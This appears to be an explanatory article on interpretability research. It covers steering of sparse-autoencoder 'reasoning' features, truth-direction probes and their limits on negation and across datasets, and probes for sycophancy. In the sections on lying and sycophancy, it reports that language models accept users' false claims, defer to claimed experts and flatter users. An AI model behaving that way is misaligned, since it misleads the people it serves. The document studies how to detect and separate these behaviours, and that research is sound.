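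They also steered the three highest-ranked features in the larger Gemma 3 model, adding each at twice the highest strength it reached on the reasoning texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
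| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The lay summary of the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describes the effect on benchmark performance as small, which doesn't fit a fall from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the steering may have stopped the model from giving usable answers. Strong steering in almost any direction might do that. Researchers would need to compare these features with random directions of the same length to learn whether the features have a special connection with reasoning.

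### Why a truth direction can fail on "not"

Truth seems easier to test than reasoning, because researchers can collect statements that are plainly true or false. They run a model on each statement and train a probe on the activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, .5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

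In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier that did this accurately for affirmative statements, meaning those without a "not". Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones, and concluded that it had learned something that goes with truth only in the training examples. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by describing each activation vector with two directions:

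activation vector ≈ topic average + (truth × general direction) + (truth × polarity × polarity-sensitive direction)

Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Polarity is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In this invented example, the general direction is (1, 0), the polarity-sensitive direction is (0, 1.5), and the topic average is zero.

| Statement | Activation vector | Score on (1, 1.5) | Score on (1, 0) |
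|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements cannot separate the two directions, because both numbers change together. It might learn their sum, (1, 1.5), which ranks the negated statements in the wrong order. The general direction ranks all four statements correctly, but a probe needs negated examples to find it.

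The second number in each vector is positive whenever the sentence mentions both Paris and France, with or without "not". "These names belong together" is therefore a good rival label for the polarity-sensitive direction. For affirmative statements of this kind, that label and "truth" always lead to the same prediction.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and inventors, and a negated version of each statement. In a Llama 3 model, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of .98. A classifier based on it also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or". In role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem, the classifier correctly sorted about 94 per cent of 104 clear lies and truthful replies. Similar pairs of directions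 appeared in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models.

The result depends on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used in Llama 3, each explained about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more of the variation than the polarity-sensitive one, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

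Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not truth directions in general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that failure on negation also depends on the model, more than on the type of probe. Levinstein and Herrmann's finding therefore shows that one probe should have had a narrower label, but not that language models lack a general truth direction.

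### Do truth directions agree across datasets?

Statements about cities and chemical elements are simple and have similar wording. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven more varied datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. Probes often worked across similar general-knowledge datasets but transferred poorly between most others. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below .5. Among probes trained to use only a few of the activation vector's numbers, most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of those numbers.

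Low cosine similarity between two probes is weaker evidence that they measure different things than it seems. For example, probes with directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine similarity of −.6, but they will give nearly the same rankings if the second coordinate hardly varies in real activations. Weighting the coordinates by their variances, say 1 and .01, raises the similarity to .92. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a similarity weighted in this way explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity.

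Ying and colleagues studied five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within fiction, and in ethics, where "true" meant that the statement described acceptable behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about .55, on two datasets about lying. In one, the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they broke that instruction.

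The word "truth" covers several different things in these studies.

| Study | What the probe had to detect |
|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues; Poulis and colleagues | Whether a statement is true |
| Azizian and colleagues | Whether the model's answer is correct |
| Ying and colleagues, user with claimed expertise | Whether the model changed its answer to match the user's |
| Ying and colleagues, dishonest role | Whether a statement broke an instruction to lie |

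A statement can be false without being a lie, as when someone makes an honest mistake. When a model changes its answer in response to a user with a PhD, its internal estimate of the right answer may also have changed, so the label "lying" needs testing too. A probe that detects false statements but not these "lies" may be accurately named.

### A broad label that partly survived

Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets worked well on each one. They concluded that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training a probe on a single dataset may not recover it. Azizian and colleagues were more pessimistic because performance fell substantially when they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh.

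The two results are compatible, because Ying and colleagues' combined probe was trained on examples from every dataset. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven of their datasets, and it did only slightly worse than separate probes. Adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well. A combined probe could therefore succeed because it contains several narrow directions, a possibility Ying and colleagues also mention.

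Transfer to a subject the probe has never seen is better evidence for a general direction. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe at layer 25, trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated true from false statements about cities, including negated and combined ones, with an average AUROC of .96. Shared wording and pairs of names that belong together can't explain this result, because sums and sentences about cities have almost no words in common.

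Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general test against the rival label "wording". Researchers first measure how well a predictor that sees only the text can do, and call this the floor. The best possible score is the ceiling, and the useful number is

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is .90, a probe that scores .85 recovers 88 per cent of the headroom between floor and ceiling when the floor is .50, but only 50 per cent when the floor is .80. Garg compared the results of four influential probing studies, including one about truth, with such a floor. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

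Truth probes have had mixed results in other settings. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements about cities did much worse when the model had to count how many cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of .57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached .82. Asking "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the directions considerably. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports good transfer to short conversations that end in a lie, but worse transfer to other formats.

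"Truth" has therefore held up much better than "reasoning" did, at least for simple statements and in suitable layers. Even there, steering a model with a direction that detects truth may not make it more truthful. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability it gave the right answer to the probability it gave a wrong one. Narrow directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. All the effects were small, and the comparison favoured the narrow directions, many of which came from factual data.

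### Sycophancy as agreement and as praise

Language models sometimes accept users' mistakes and sometimes flatter them, and researchers call both "sycophancy". Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether a single mechanism is responsible. They compared three behaviours:

- sycophantic agreement, in which the model accepts a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the right answer to a neutral question;
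- genuine agreement, in which the model accepts a claim that is true;
- sycophantic praise, in which the model praises the user extravagantly, whether or not the claim is true.

They built nine datasets from arithmetic problems and simple facts, and varied whether the claim was true independently of whether it came with praise. If praise had appeared only with false claims, they could not have distinguished a direction for praise from one for agreement. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction by subtracting the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it.

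In the early layers of the main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about .99. It fell to about .07 by layer 25 and then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below .2 in all layers. The early layers seem to represent only that the model is agreeing, while the later ones distinguish true claims from false ones.

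Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the behaviour they targeted and for the other behaviour that changed most.

| Model | Direction | Target behaviour | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
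| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Sycophantic praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Sycophantic praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The figures give good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, but weaker evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate from each other, because the model already accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones before steering. The researchers pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A model with a single tendency to agree with the user could produce the same pattern. Strengthening that tendency would mainly make the model accept more false claims, since it already accepted nearly all the true ones, and weakening it would mainly make the model reject more true claims, since it already rejected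 nearly all the false ones.

Other results are evidence against a single direction controlling all three behaviours. Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours. They also tested questions about popular misconceptions. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8 per cent of its outputs on these questions, so steering could either increase or decrease sycophantic agreement. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9.

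In longer conversations with users who held false beliefs, the sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine agreement direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals). Sycophantic and genuine agreement are probably separable, though less cleanly than agreement and praise.

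The narrower label "sycophantic agreement" is also open to question. By definition, sycophantic agreement always ends in a false answer and genuine agreement in a true one, so the direction that separates them might represent the truth of the answer instead of deference to the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that truth isn't the whole explanation. In Llama models trained as chat assistants, probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with AUROCs of only .59 and .62, compared with .74 in the versions without that training.

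### Why steering "sycophancy" as a whole can still work

Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" successfully without separating agreement from praise, but this would work as readily with two unconnected mechanisms as with one. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples will overlap with both behaviours. If praise has the direction (1, 0) and agreement (0, 1), an equal mixture of examples gives (0.5, 0.5), and pushing along it increases both.

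Defenders of the broad label can reply that it describes behaviour and doesn't need a single mechanism. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later article with the same first author, treats excessive praise and subtler kinds of affirmation, such as accepting the user's framing of a problem, as signs of one tendency to flatter users. It also cites evidence that experts consistently recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic, although they disagree about many other behaviours. This is a reasonable use of the word, just as a doctor can call coughing and sneezing "cold symptoms" even though they involve different reflexes.

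*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score might have different faults, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict, and that the same remedy might not work for both. Most existing tests measure agreement, and Vennemeyer and colleagues had no realistic test of praise. A company that trains its model to stop accepting users' mistakes should therefore measure flattery separately before calling the model less sycophantic.
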